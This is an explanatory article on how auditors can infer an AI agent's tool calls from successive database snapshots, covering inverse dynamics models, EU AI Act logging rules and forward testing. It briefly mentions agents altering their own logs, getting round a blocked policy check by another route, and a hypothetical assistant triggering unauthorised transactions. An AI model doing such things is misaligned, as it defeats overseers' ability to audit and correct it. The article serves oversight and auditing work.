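# Reconstructing an AI agent's actions from state-only logs

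## What is a state-only log, and why might an audit have nothing else?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that can act on other systems as well as produce text. It runs commands, edits files, queries databases and sends messages. A state-only log is a time-ordered series of copies of whatever the agent was working on, such as a folder copied on Monday and again on Tuesday, or a database table copied at ten o'clock and again at ten past. It shows the state at each point but not the actions that changed it. An auditor trying to establish what the agent did, whether after a problem or as a routine check, would first look for a log of its commands, but sometimes only the copies exist. Reconstruction is the attempt to infer the missing actions from the differences between one copy and the next.

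Reconstructing actions from recorded states is an older problem than AI agents. Digital forensic examiners have long inferred what a user did from traces on a disk, and robotics researchers infer a demonstrator's movements from unlabeled video. Methods from both fields are relevant to agents, but we first need a common vocabulary to describe them.

### An agent that handles customer accounts

Suppose a company uses an agent to manage its customers' accounts. The agent has five tools, which let it read an account, change the account's status, post a credit to the balance, change the postal address and email the customer. The accounts are in a database table with columns for balance, status and address. A backup job independent of the agent copies the table every ten minutes.

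The agent's environment is the set of systems it can observe or change. A *state* is the recorded condition of that environment at one moment, which here means one copy of the table. It excludes customers' inboxes, which are part of the environment but aren't copied by the backup job. An *action* is one thing the agent does to or through its environment, together with its arguments, which are the values it passes to a tool. For example, "post a credit of 40.00 to account 4417" is an action, while "post a credit" is only the name of a tool. A *transition* is a pair of consecutive states.

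The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses an action in a given state. For an agent built on a language model, the rule is usually probabilistic, so the same account and the same complaint may lead to a credit on one run and an apologetic email on another. The rule results from the model, its instructions and the rest of its input at that moment, and nobody writes it down. An auditor who knows something about the policy can still use that knowledge to judge which of several possible actions was most likely.

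### Three records of one session

Between 10:00 and 10:20 the agent deals with account 4417. An action log of the session has five lines.

| Time | Tool | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Read account | 4417 |
| 10:04 | Set status | 4417, active |
| 10:05 | Post credit | 4417, 40.00 |
| 10:13 | Set address | 4417, 31 Quay Street |
| 10:14 | Send email | 4417, confirmation of new address |

A full transcript would contain all of this, along with the customer's messages, the company's instructions to the agent, the text the model produced between tool calls, and the data each tool returned. From the transcript, an auditor might learn that the customer wrote from an unfamiliar email address, and that the agent considered asking for proof of identity but decided against it, neither of which appears in the action log.

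The state-only log of the same twenty minutes consists of three copies of one row.

| Time of copy | Balance | Status | Address |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 120.00 | frozen | 8 Mill Lane |
| 10:10 | 160.00 | active | 8 Mill Lane |
| 10:20 | 160.00 | active | 31 Quay Street |

The table reduces the five actions to two transitions. In the first, the balance rose by 40.00 and the freeze disappeared, but the table doesn't show which change came first, or whether the increase was one credit of 40.00 or two of 20.00. A transition's *candidate set* is all the actions, or sequences of actions, that are consistent with it. The reading at 10:02 and the email at 10:14 are *silent actions*, which change no column, so the table would look the same if they had never happened. Nothing in the three rows links the changes to the agent, either. A clerk could have corrected the address at 10:13, which would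 make the correction an *outside change*, one that the audited agent did not cause.

State copies have two advantages over an action log. A line in an action log may record a call that failed, whereas a balance that went from 120.00 to 160.00 did change. The backup job also runs separately from the agent, so a fault in the agent's logging leaves the copies intact. An auditor who has both records would want to compare them, but the audit is harder when only the copies exist.

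### Why the action log is missing

Often nobody recorded the actions, and sometimes the organisation wrongly believes it did. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak, a vice-president at the security firm LevelBlue, describes asking organisations for their logs and hearing three days later that they cannot find them, or do not store them although they thought they did. She is discussing shadow AI, which is employees' use of AI tools without their employer's approval. She speaks from her own experience and gives no counts, so her account does not show how common the problem is. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) similarly write in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that investigators can usually acquire the logs from a model's serving software if they exist, and that the main constraint is often whether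 they do.

Speed is a weak reason to leave actions out of a log. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) reports on Aegis, a software layer that intercepts each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record of the tool's name, its full arguments and its output. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while the language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. The researchers built Aegis themselves and say that independent replication would strengthen the case. Privacy is a more serious reason. A log with full arguments would hold every address the account agent ever changed, and European data protection law discourages keeping personal data beyond what is needed.

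Some organisations settle for a log that omits the arguments of each call. Nian and colleagues give the example of a database call logged without the query or the data that came back. In the account setting, the line would read "post credit, 10:05", with no account number or amount. The auditor would know that the agent did something with money but would have to check the copies of the table to find out what.

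An audit may have only a state-only log because the other logs have been deleted. Most logging systems overwrite or delete old entries on a schedule, and Wityak says that this loss starts the moment an incident occurs. In her experience, the first record to be lost is likely to be the firewall's log of outgoing connections to AI services, which is often gone before her team arrives. OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, deletes its runtime logs after 24 hours, according to a forensic study of it.

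A record of the agent's actions may also exist but be held by another party. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical case in which a financial advisory firm deploys another company's assistant, and the assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The firm can collect prompts, tool-call traces and records of policy checks, while the company that supplied the model can examine the model itself. An outside regulator starts with the reported outputs and whatever the firm chooses to provide, and there is no standard procedure yet for obtaining the rest. Who holds which records can also depend on the system's architecture. If an agent that manages a company's accounts runs on a vendor's servers and reaches the company's database over the network, the vendor has the list of tool calls and the company has only its database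 backups. If a contract dispute or the vendor's insolvency then prevented the company from getting that list, it would have only a state-only log of its own accounts.

People also lose records when they paste an agent's output into reports, emails and ticketing systems, which keep the text but drop the data about how the agent produced it. Nian and colleagues regard this loss as a structural feature of deployments that involve several parties, though they don't measure how common it is. And an agent with access to its own records can alter them, so even an existing log may be incomplete.

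The copies of the customer table survive all this because the table is a business record rather than evidence from the AI system. The company needs it to bill customers, so it keeps the table and backs it up. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the evidence from AI systems by how fast it decays, following an older ranking for ordinary computers. Near the top are the text that the model had before it when it acted and the tool calls in transit, which usually disappear with the request unless some component captured them at the time. Stored traces of an agent's tool calls rank lower and can be recovered only if the software that runs the agent wrote them down.

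### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require some organisations to keep logs. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which are AI in products subject to certain EU product legislation (Annex I) and AI for listed sensitive uses (Annex III). Article 12, reproduced with this year's amendments in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires these systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring once the system is on the market, and to monitoring by the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

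Article 12 of the EU AI Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems. Their logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Every other high-risk system must provide a level of traceability appropriate to its intended purpose. The Article does not mention commands or their arguments, so it is debatable whether a list of tool names or a set of table copies would satisfy it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI systems share, because many failures arise in delegation and oversight rather than in any single output.

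Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers respectively to keep the automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs with the documentation they must already keep under financial services law. Article 21(2) gives a competent authority access to a provider's logs on a reasoned request. All these duties cover logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", so the vendor problem can still arise, although Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and most of its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The six-month minimum can also run out before anyone notices an error. If a customer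 notices a wrong balance after eight months, the company may have lawfully deleted the log but still have the backups.

None of these duties applies yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* records that the amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. Under the adopted text (Council of the European Union, 2026), the logging and retention duties start on 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. The Act covers a high-risk system already on the market or in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A company that introduces its account agent now and leaves the design alone may therefore never need an Article 12 log. An agent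 that only posts credits and corrects addresses also may not count as high-risk.

Expectations for agents go further than the statute, but they are not binding. Under the auditability principle, as researchers, developers and government safety institutes now formulate it, authorised parties should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and after it. The agent's developer is expected to build logging that captures inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and the model's reasoning, including the plans it rejected. The deployer is expected to protect the log against tampering. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them is expected to keep their records consistent. A company with only table copies has some or all of the outcomes and must infer the rest.

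### What an audit has to establish

How much of the remainder an auditor needs depends on the question. *Auditable Agents*, a position paper by Nian and colleagues, lists five parts of a defensible finding: the action, its context, the verdict on whether it complied with a stated policy, the component or person responsible, and the guarantee that nobody has altered the evidence.

They split the first part in two, because an action can appear in a record without being recoverable from it. *Action coverage* is the share of relevant actions for which at least one field survives. *Record fidelity* is the fraction of the fields needed to reconstruct an action's effect that survive, averaged over only the actions that appear.

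The session on account 4417 shows that a log can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. Suppose that reconstructing an action takes the tool's name, the account number and, where there is one, the value passed. The five-line action log has a coverage of 1 and a fidelity of 1. A log with tool names alone still has a coverage of 1, since every action appears, but its fidelity drops to 0.37. The three table copies show the effects of only three of the five actions, so their coverage is 0.6. For each of those three, the copies preserve the account number and the new value but not the tool's name, so their fidelity is 0.67. These two figures overstate how much the copies reveal, because they depend on assuming that the agent made every change and that nothing else moved the balance in the same ten minutes.

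An auditor with a state-only log can't calculate coverage after an incident, because the denominator is the number of relevant actions the agent took, which the auditor doesn't have. The measure is better suited to a rehearsal, in which the company runs the agent with full logging, sets that log aside and checks how much the table copies would have preserved.

A missing field does the most damage to the audit's verdict. Nian and colleagues consider only structural policies, which are conditions that a machine can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval from the user". These are the company's demands on the agent, so "requirement" is a safer word for them than "policy", which can also mean the agent's own policy. Checking a record against a requirement has three possible results: the agent complied, the agent violated the requirement, or the record makes the question undecidable.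 An undecidable result supports neither compliance nor violation, so an auditor who reports it as "no violation found" has misreported it.

An agent might be required to get a supervisor's approval before lifting a freeze on an account. To check whether it did, an auditor needs to know which account changed, how its status changed, when it changed, and when a supervisor approved the change. If only the agent has permission to change statuses, nobody disputes who lifted the freeze. The auditor can see from the copies of the table that account 4417 went from frozen to active between 10:00 and 10:10. But the table has no column for approvals and no other record of them survives, so the auditor cannot tell whether the agent met the requirement for this account or any other in the table.

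Even if the company copied the table every second for a year, the approval would be missing from every copy. An auditor who could prove that the agent called the status tool at 10:04 with the value "active" would still not know whether approval was given. Nian and colleagues state the general proposition that a requirement is undecidable if it depends on a field missing from the record of every step that could bear on it, however many events the log contains. They concede that the result is not deep. It follows almost immediately from their definition, which counts a requirement as decidable only if every field it depends on survives somewhere in the record.

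A log that includes every field a requirement depends on may still not show whether the agent complied. Suppose the table had a column with the approver's name and the time of approval. An approval at 9:50 would settle the matter in the agent's favour, but one at 10:06 would not, because copies taken ten minutes apart cannot show whether the freeze ended before or after the approval. The definition can also class a case as undecidable when an auditor could decide it. Suppose the company requires approval only for credits above 25.00, and a log with amounts shows that no credit exceeded 10.00. An auditor can report compliance without seeing any approvals, but the case is undecidable under the definition because the requirement depends on the missing approval field. It seems better to work out case by case which fields a requirement needs.

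The other parts of a finding are also hard to establish when only states survive. If the database had refused the agent's first attempt to lift the freeze and the agent had then succeeded by another route, the copies would show only a change from frozen to active. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that sends an email after a policy check has blocked an earlier version. Without a record of the blocked attempt, the auditor cannot tell whether the agent was doing ordinary work or evading the check. The company also cannot prove the integrity of its backups by signing them today, because a signature protects a file only from the moment of signing and does not show that the file was intact before.

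Their paper includes experiments on recovery without logs. The method hides a statistical signal in the text that each of several cooperating agents writes, so that someone with the key can later work out which agent wrote which passage. It attributed between 82% and 87% of tokens, the word fragments that language models produce, to the right agent. But the method must be set up before the incident, and although it can identify the author of a text, it would not reveal which tool call changed a row in a table.

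*Auditable Agents* states that later analysis cannot recover a field that nobody recorded and that left no trace in the surviving data. The supervisor's approval is such a field. The call that lifted the freeze can still be identified, even though its name appears in none of the three copies, because the status column changed from frozen to active and only one of the agent's five tools can make that change.

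## How does an inverse dynamics model infer the action behind a state change?

The lifted freeze points to a single tool, but many other changes could come from any of several tools. For those changes, the auditor needs to know how probable each tool is. An *inverse dynamics model* (IDM) gives the probability of each action from the states before and after it. The dynamics of an environment are the rules by which an action turns one state into the next. An IDM is called inverse because it works from the result back to the action.

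### Bayes' rule for actions

Suppose the company gives its agent a sixth tool, which refunds a charge, and adds a column to the table showing whether the customer has an open case. A refund of 20.00 and a credit of 20.00 raise the balance by the same amount, so the balance alone doesn't show which one the agent made. But a refund closes the case with probability 0.8, and a credit closes it with probability 0.1. For this kind of complaint, the agent chooses a refund 60% of the time and a credit 40% of the time. One copy of the table shows an open case, and the next shows a closed case and a balance 20.00 higher. The auditor wants the probability that the agent made a refund.

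Write s for the state before, s′ for the state after and a for the action, and read the vertical bar as "given". Morin, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning*, write the probability of a whole transition as a product:

p(s, a, s′) = p(s) × π(a | s) × p(s′ | s, a)

Here p(s) is how often the environment is in state s, π(a | s) is the agent's policy, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. A *forward model* is a model or working copy of the environment that supplies p(s′ | s, a).

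The auditor already knows s and s′. To get the probability of an action given both, we divide the product by the total probability of seeing those two states together, which is the sum of the same product over every action a′ the agent could have taken. The term p(s) appears above and below the line and cancels, which leaves Bayes' rule:

p(a | s, s′) = p(s′ | s, a) π(a | s) / Σ over a′ of p(s′ | s, a′) π(a′ | s)

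The forward probability, p(s′ | s, a), is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. It depends on the environment, so an auditor could estimate it by running the refund tool many times on a test copy of the system. The policy, π(a | s), is the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s, without considering the result. The denominator is the overall probability of the recorded change, and dividing by it makes the probabilities of the possible actions add up to 1.

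| Action | Policy | Probability of closing the case | Product | Inferred probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| Credit | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The products add up to 0.52, so the probability of a refund is 0.48 / 0.52, or about 92%. If the case had stayed open, the products would have been 0.12 for a refund and 0.36 for a credit, and the probability of a refund would have fallen to 25%. Without the case column, the record would fit both actions equally well, so the probability of a refund would stay at the original 60%. Over many such complaints, an auditor who always chose the more likely action would be right 84% of the time with the case column and 60% of the time without it.

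An action that could never produce s′ has a forward probability of zero, so it drops out of the sum. The remaining actions are the candidate set. But an action that the auditor forgot to include also gets no probability, however likely it was, and the auditor can't detect the omission from the formula alone.

When the forward probabilities are equal, the inferred action depends only on the policy. Morin and colleagues describe a simulated maze in which the agent sometimes stays where it is, whatever move it chose. When its position hasn't changed, every move fits the record equally well, and even a perfect IDM can only return the policy's probabilities. The account agent's silent actions have the same effect. Even if the auditor knew that the agent took exactly one action between two identical copies of the table, reading an account and sending an email would both fit, and only the agent's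 habits would make one more likely than the other.

So far a has stood for a single action, but an agent can take several actions in ten minutes. In that case a must stand for a sequence of actions, and the sum runs over every sequence that fits the state change. Most of the models described below avoid this by using states recorded more often and assigning one action to each pair of consecutive states.

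### Training on logged examples

An auditor rarely knows the agent's policy or the environment's transition probabilities. The policy is implicit in a language model, and whether a refund closes a case may depend on what the customer wrote. An inverse dynamics model (IDM) learns p(a | s, s′), the probability of an action given the states before and after it, directly from examples with recorded actions.

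Training starts with logged triples of a state, the action taken in it and the next state. The company could collect them by running the account agent with full logging for a few weeks and copying the row before and after every call. The model, usually a neural network, takes the two states in each triple and scores every possible action. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

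The training program then compares those probabilities with the action in the log. It uses the log-likelihood loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true action. If the action was a refund and the model gave refunds a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11, but if the model gave them 0.1, the loss is 2.30. Writing h for the model's probability, the average over N triples is:

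loss = −(1/N) Σ log h(aᵢ | sᵢ, s′ᵢ)

The program adjusts the network's parameters in small steps that lower this average. A network can lower the average by memorising the examples, so developers normally hold back some triples and stop training when the error on those starts to rise.

The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the log. Suppose the log contains 13 transitions with a raised balance and a newly closed case, 12 of them refunds and one a credit. A model that gave refunds a probability of 1 would have an infinite loss on the credit, and one that gave them 0.5 would have a high loss on the 12 refunds. The best value is 12/13, or about 92%. Bayes' rule gave the same answer, although the network never computed the policy or the forward probability.

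Morin and colleagues state that training recovers the true p(a | s, s′) given unlimited labelled examples and a flexible enough model. This probability is specific to the policy that produced the examples, so the model's probabilities would be inaccurate for an agent with different habits. A model has good *calibration* if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, the actions it infers with 92% probability should be correct about 92% of the time. Limited data doesn't guarantee good calibration, so an auditor would have to test for it.

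### What the model outputs

Actions on a computer screen are harder to describe than a choice among six tools, because a click has a position and typing has content. Song, Song and colleagues (2025) trained an IDM for this setting in *Watch and Learn*, using more than 600,000 logged triples of screenshot, action and next screenshot. They collected the triples with an automated program that opened live web pages and acted on them, so nobody had to label the actions by hand. The program took common actions such as clicks more often, so the model's prior, in terms of Bayes' rule, reflects how often the program took each action.

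The network takes two consecutive screenshots and has three outputs:

- The type of action, as probabilities for click, release, scroll, type, wait and move.
- The position, for clicks, moves and typing. The model divides each axis of the screen into 1,000 steps and gives a probability for each step, which made training more stable than predicting a continuous number.
- The typed text, which a small language model writes out piece by piece from the two images.

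Each training example contributes a loss only for the outputs that apply to it. A scroll has a loss for the action type, a click for the type and position, and typing for all three outputs.

These choices limit what an auditor could learn from such a model. It represents a drag as a click, a move and a release, which an auditor can piece together. But it gives scrolls no arguments, so the output shows that somebody scrolled but not how far or in which direction. The model also has to infer typed text from the screen alone. If a password field shows eight dots, the model can output eight characters, but it can't determine from the images which ones were typed.

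When an agent works in text, its actions are also text, so a language model can serve as the IDM. *ENVRL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds this as an extra objective during reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries tasks and receives a reward for success. It splits the agent's recent runs into triples and trains the agent's language model to predict the action between two consecutive observations. The loss is again −log p(a | s, s′). A second extra objective trains the model to predict the next observation from the current one and the action. Both have a small weight relative to the main objective, starting at 0.1 or 0.2 depending on model size and shrinking during training.

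The prompt for the inverse exercise contains a description of the task, the two most recent observations with their actions, and the observations before and after the missing action. It also lists, in random order, the actions the environment allowed at that point, and the model picks the one that best explains the change. Wang and colleagues always include the true action in the list so that the exercise has an answer. An auditor with a state-only log can't be sure that the list includes the true action, and doesn't have the two earlier actions.

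Wang and colleagues' results measure how well the agent performs its tasks, not how often the model names the right action. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, their smaller agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks when trained with both exercises and 64.5% without the inverse one, which suggests that the inverse exercise is useful for training. They also note that in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the observations implicitly encode the action, which makes the inference easier. Database rows usually don't contain such clues.

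### From imitation learning to Minecraft videos

Researchers built these models to help train agents rather than to audit them. The method comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a policy by copying a demonstrator. In the simplest form of imitation learning, *behavioural cloning*, a network learns to predict the demonstrator's action from the current state. That requires a record of the actions, which videos of people doing things don't contain.

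*Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2018) uses an IDM to infer the missing actions. The agent first acts at random in a simulated environment, recording each action with the states before and after it. It trains an IDM on these triples by maximising the likelihood of the recorded actions. It then receives demonstrations that consist only of states, runs the IDM over each transition, and takes the most probable action as the demonstrator's. Finally, it applies behavioural cloning to the states and inferred actions. Torabi and colleagues cite earlier work that inferred actions in a similar way from a single demonstration, or with known equations of motion.

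The tests covered four control problems, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a simulated four-legged robot run. Training the IDM took 1,000 random steps for the pole and 500,000 for the robot. The resulting policies performed about as well as those from methods that had access to the demonstrator's actions, except on the MountainCar problem, where they did worse. As with *ENVRL*, the score measured task performance, so it would not have reflected wrong action labels that didn't harm the policy.

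In one version of the method, the agent repeats the cycle by trying out the policy it has just learned, adding the new triples to its data and retraining the IDM. Torabi and colleagues found that this extra practice generally improved the policy, which they attribute to better estimates of the demonstrator's actions. Bayes' rule suggests that the estimates improve not only because there is more data, but also because a partly trained imitator chooses actions more as the demonstrator does. Random exploration gives every action roughly equal weight in π(a | s).

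Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, applied the idea to Minecraft on a much larger scale. They paid contractors to play while software recorded the screen, keys and mouse, and trained an IDM on 1,962 hours of these recordings. They used the IDM to label about 70,000 hours of gameplay video from the internet and trained a policy on the result. Unlike Torabi and colleagues, they didn't rely on the agent to generate the IDM's training data. An agent's data can't show the IDM what actions look like in parts of the game the agent never reaches, but human players reach most of the parts that matter.

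Baker and colleagues' IDM has a separate output for each key and for each direction of mouse movement. They point out a weakness of separate outputs when they discuss their policy, which they originally designed the same way. If players in some situation either move forward and attack, or move left and drop an item, with equal probability, independent outputs can at best give each of the four keys a probability of 0.5. Each of the 16 possible combinations then has a probability of 1/16, so the two that actually occur get only 12.5% between them. An auditor should therefore be careful about reading the most probable value of each output as one action. If a refund of 20.00 and a credit of 25.00 are about equally likely, separate outputs for tool and amount may yield a refund of 25.00, which matches neither candidate.

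#### Why later frames help

The Minecraft IDM takes in 128 consecutive frames, about six seconds of play, and infers the action at each frame from the frames before and after it. Its first layer combines each frame with the two before it and the two after it, and Baker and colleagues found that layer extremely important. A policy sees only past frames. When a player stands in front of a tree, a policy has to work out what the player intends in order to predict whether they will chop the tree or walk around it. If the next frames show the tree cracking, an IDM can infer the action from the game's mechanics alone, which are much simpler than the range of things people do in the game.

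But these advantages come from seeing the action's result, and the next state alone often shows it. If the recorded state were complete and the agent chose its actions from that state alone, the frames after s′ would add nothing, because everything the action changed would already be in s′. Later frames help because records are incomplete. A screen shows only part of the game, and a key press may take a few frames to have a visible effect. The table of accounts is also incomplete. If the company's billing system added a line to the customer's next statement after a refund but not after a credit, a copy from the following morning could distinguish the two when the 10:10 copy could not. Later states can also help when the agent remembers what it did, for example if it always rechecks the balance after a credit and that check leaves a trace.

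For the last frames of a clip, the model has few or no later frames to use. Baker and colleagues address this by moving their window along the video 64 frames at a time and keeping only the labels from the middle 64, so only the very start and end of a video have weaker labels. This may not help an auditor, because if the company shut its agent down as soon as something went wrong, the actions of most interest are at the end of the log.

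#### Labelling data is not auditing

How much an error matters also depends on why the actions are being labelled. A policy trained on 70,000 hours of video can tolerate many wrong labels as long as they aren't all biased in the same direction. Song and colleagues ran their screen model over 53,125 tutorial videos to produce examples for training and guiding agents, and discarded footage that was blurred, cropped or not a screen recording. An audit may depend on a single transition, and the auditor can't swap it for a clearer one. Taking the most probable action is reasonable when labelling in bulk, but in an audit it would give the same finding for the refund inferred with 92% probability and one inferred with 55%, so an auditor should keep the model's probabilities for all the possible actions.

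### Why an IDM can need less labelled data than a policy

Labelled triples are likely to be scarce in an audit, so it helps that an IDM can often learn from fewer of them than a policy can. In Minecraft, Baker and colleagues found their IDM about a hundred times more data-efficient than a behavioural cloning model trained on the same recordings, and as little as 100 hours of labelled play was enough to train a fairly accurate IDM. This is surprising at first, because an IDM takes two states as input where a policy takes one, and more inputs usually require more data.

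Morin and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that the rule an IDM has to learn is often simpler than the expert's policy. In their maze experiments, an expert always takes the correct route to the exit, moving one square at a time. An IDM can infer each move by subtracting the old position from the new one. A difference of (1, 0) means right, (−1, 0) means left, and so on. A linear classifier, which is a very simple model, can represent that rule, and it reached perfect accuracy given enough examples. The same kind of classifier never learned the expert's policy, which requires knowing the way out from every square. A larger network could learn the policy, but it needed more examples than the IDM, and the gap widened as the maze grew from 10 by 10 squares to 50 by 50.

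Changing the exit from one run to the next had a similar effect. A policy needs the exit's location to choose a step, but an IDM can identify a step to the right without it, because that step looks the same wherever the agent is heading. Likewise, the account agent has to read the complaint to decide whether to change a customer's address, but an IDM can identify the change from which column is different.

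The other explanation is that seeing the next state can reduce the average uncertainty about the action and never increases it, and less random targets usually take fewer examples to learn. Entropy measures this uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin flip has one bit. In the refund example, the policy's 60/40 split has an entropy of 0.97 bits, and seeing whether the case closed reduces it to an average of 0.59. Morin and colleagues tested the effect on an open grid where the agent had to reach the opposite corner and every route of right and down moves was equally short. When the expert chose between right and down more randomly, behavioural cloning from a small sample got worse. A policy trained on an IDM's labels worsened much less, because the move could still be identified from each step's change in state.

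The advantage depends on the environment. Morin and colleagues also compared the methods on 16 simple video games, scoring them by how well the resulting policies played. Policies trained on an IDM's labels played far better than behavioural cloning in nine games, and modestly better or no better in the others. The average gain was larger in games where the agent moves only in response to its actions than in games where momentum, gravity or moving platforms cause part of each change. The gain also correlated, though imperfectly, with how much the next state reduced uncertainty about the action.

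The subtraction rule works in the maze because the expert never walks into a wall. A failed move leaves the position unchanged, and inferring the action then requires knowing the policy. An account agent whose calls sometimes fail would cause the same difficulty. Morin and colleagues also assume that the labelled and unlabelled transitions come from the same expert doing the same task. They describe data from a different source as the more practical case and leave it for later work. Their result is that an IDM tends to be closer to its target than a policy trained on the same number of examples, which doesn't mean that the number is enough to support an audit finding about one account.

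### Learning codes for changes without labels

A company with years of table copies but only a few logged calls might want to learn from the copies as well. *Latent action models* do this by learning their own codes for the changes between states. *Imitating Latent Policies from Observation* (Edwards et al., 2018) described an early version. Morin and colleagues work with a later one, LAPO (Schmidt and Jiang, 2024), which trains two networks together. The first takes the states before and after a change and produces a code, z. The second takes the state before and z, and predicts the state after. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the real state after, s′, so this stage uses no logged actions.

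Without a limit on the code, the first network could copy all of s′ into it, and the second could read it back out. LAPO therefore restricts how much information the code can hold by rounding it to entries in a learned list. For the second network to reproduce s′, the code then has to hold mostly what the earlier state didn't already determine, which in many environments is largely the effect of the action.

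Such a model, run on copies of the account table, might use code 1 for a raised balance with a newly closed case, code 2 for a raised balance with a case still open, and code 3 for a new address. None of these codes names a tool. Swapping codes 1 and 3 throughout both networks would leave every reproduction and every loss unchanged, so the unlabelled data can't establish that code 1 means "refund". A code might also represent a change the agent didn't cause. If the billing system added interest to balances each month, the model would need a code for that too.

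Morin and colleagues propose LAPO+, a variant of LAPO that uses labelled examples to train a small decoder, which turns each code into probabilities for real actions. If 12 of the 13 logged calls whose transitions received code 1 were refunds, the decoder would learn to give refunds a probability of 12/13 for that code. The decoder has far less to learn than a full IDM because the codes already sort the state changes into kinds. When labels were scarce, LAPO+ often produced much better game-playing policies than an ordinary IDM trained on the labelled examples alone, and it consistently did better than the original LAPO, which attaches its decoder to the policy instead. With plentiful labels, both versions tended to do worse than the simpler methods.

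The decoder can't distinguish between actions that share a code. If refunds and credits changed the table in exactly the same way, they would share a code, and more labels would only improve the estimate of how often the agent used each. Labels can come from new actions as well as old logs. Edwards and colleagues get theirs by having the agent take a limited number of real actions and matching each one to a code. With a test copy of the account system, an auditor could do much the same by calling each tool and recording which code the resulting change receives.

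## How can actions be inferred without a trained inverse model?

An auditor who has a test copy of the account system can also infer actions without a network, by trying each possible action on the earlier state and seeing which ones produce the later state. This method, called *forward testing*, uses the forward model directly instead of training an inverse one. Digital forensics examiners developed related methods for disks and printers before there were AI agents to audit.

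### Testing candidate actions on a working copy

In the second transition of the session on account 4417, the address changed from 8 Mill Lane to 31 Quay Street. The auditor tests candidates for it in four steps:

1. Load the 10:10 copy of the table into an isolated system that runs the same software as the original.
2. Run one candidate action, with its arguments.
3. Compare the resulting table with the recorded 10:20 copy.
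4. Keep the action if the two match, then reload the 10:10 copy and try the next candidate.

Setting the address to 31 Quay Street passes the test, and a credit of any amount fails it. The actions that pass are the candidate set, or at least the part of it that the auditor thought to try. Forward testing can end with no match, whereas an IDM always spreads its probability over the actions it knows. No match would mean that the auditor's list of actions to try is incomplete or that the working copy differs from the original.

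One run per candidate action is enough only if the action always has the same effect. A refund doesn't always close the customer's case, so a single test refund could fail to match the log even if the agent did issue a refund. The auditor then needs many runs of each candidate, and the share that match the log gives an estimate of the forward probability in Bayes' rule.

The comparison also has to ignore values that differ on every run, such as a random transaction number or the time of the last update. The working copy has to be isolated from outside systems, or the tests would email real customers. But then it can't get replies from outside services, so the auditor has to supply stand-ins for them.

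Forward testing requires access to the agent's tools, but not to the model that chose between them. In their hypothetical case of the financial advisory firm, Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that the firm can replay events against the components it controls but can't inspect the model. The firm could still use forward testing if those components include the tools. A company whose vendor also runs the tools would need the vendor's help.

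#### What the tests cost

Forward testing becomes slow when actions have many possible arguments. If credits can be any whole number of cents up to 100.00, there are 10,000 possible credits to a single account. At one second per test, trying them all takes just under three hours. If the agent might have posted two credits between copies, there are 100 million pairs, and testing them all takes more than three years. In general, with K possible actions at each step, there are Kⁿ sequences of n steps.

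The recorded change usually makes most of these tests unnecessary. The changed row identifies the account, the difference in balance gives the amount of a single credit, and the later state contains the new address. That leaves about one test per tool. An auditor can also abandon a sequence once it raises a balance past the recorded value, because none of the agent's tools can lower it again.

These shortcuts work less well for an agent that can run arbitrary shell commands. A script may take arguments that leave no trace in its output, and there is no complete list of scripts to try.

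### Inferring a sequence of actions

When the agent acts several times, a later state can change what the auditor should believe about an earlier action. This happens when the logged copies of the state omit part of it, because the omitted part can carry information from one step to the next.

Suppose the table has no column for open cases. The customer has one charge of 20.00, which the agent can refund once, and the table doesn't show whether the agent has refunded it. In each ten-minute interval, the agent takes one action, either a refund or a credit of 20.00. While the charge is refundable, the agent chooses a refund with probability 0.6 and a credit with probability 0.4. After a refund, it is equally likely to post a credit or to attempt a second refund, which the billing system rejects. The copies show balances of 60.00, 80.00 and 100.00.

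From the first two copies, the auditor would put the probability of a refund at 60%. To take the third into account, they can use the *forward-backward algorithm*, a standard method for sequences whose state is partly hidden. At each time t, the algorithm computes two numbers for every possible full state s, which includes whether the charge is still refundable.

The forward number, αₜ(s), is the probability of the copies up to time t together with the environment being in state s at that time. It starts as the probability of each possible initial state, and each later value comes from the one before:

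αₜ₊₁(s′) = Σ over s and a of αₜ(s) × π(a | s) × p(s′ | s, a)

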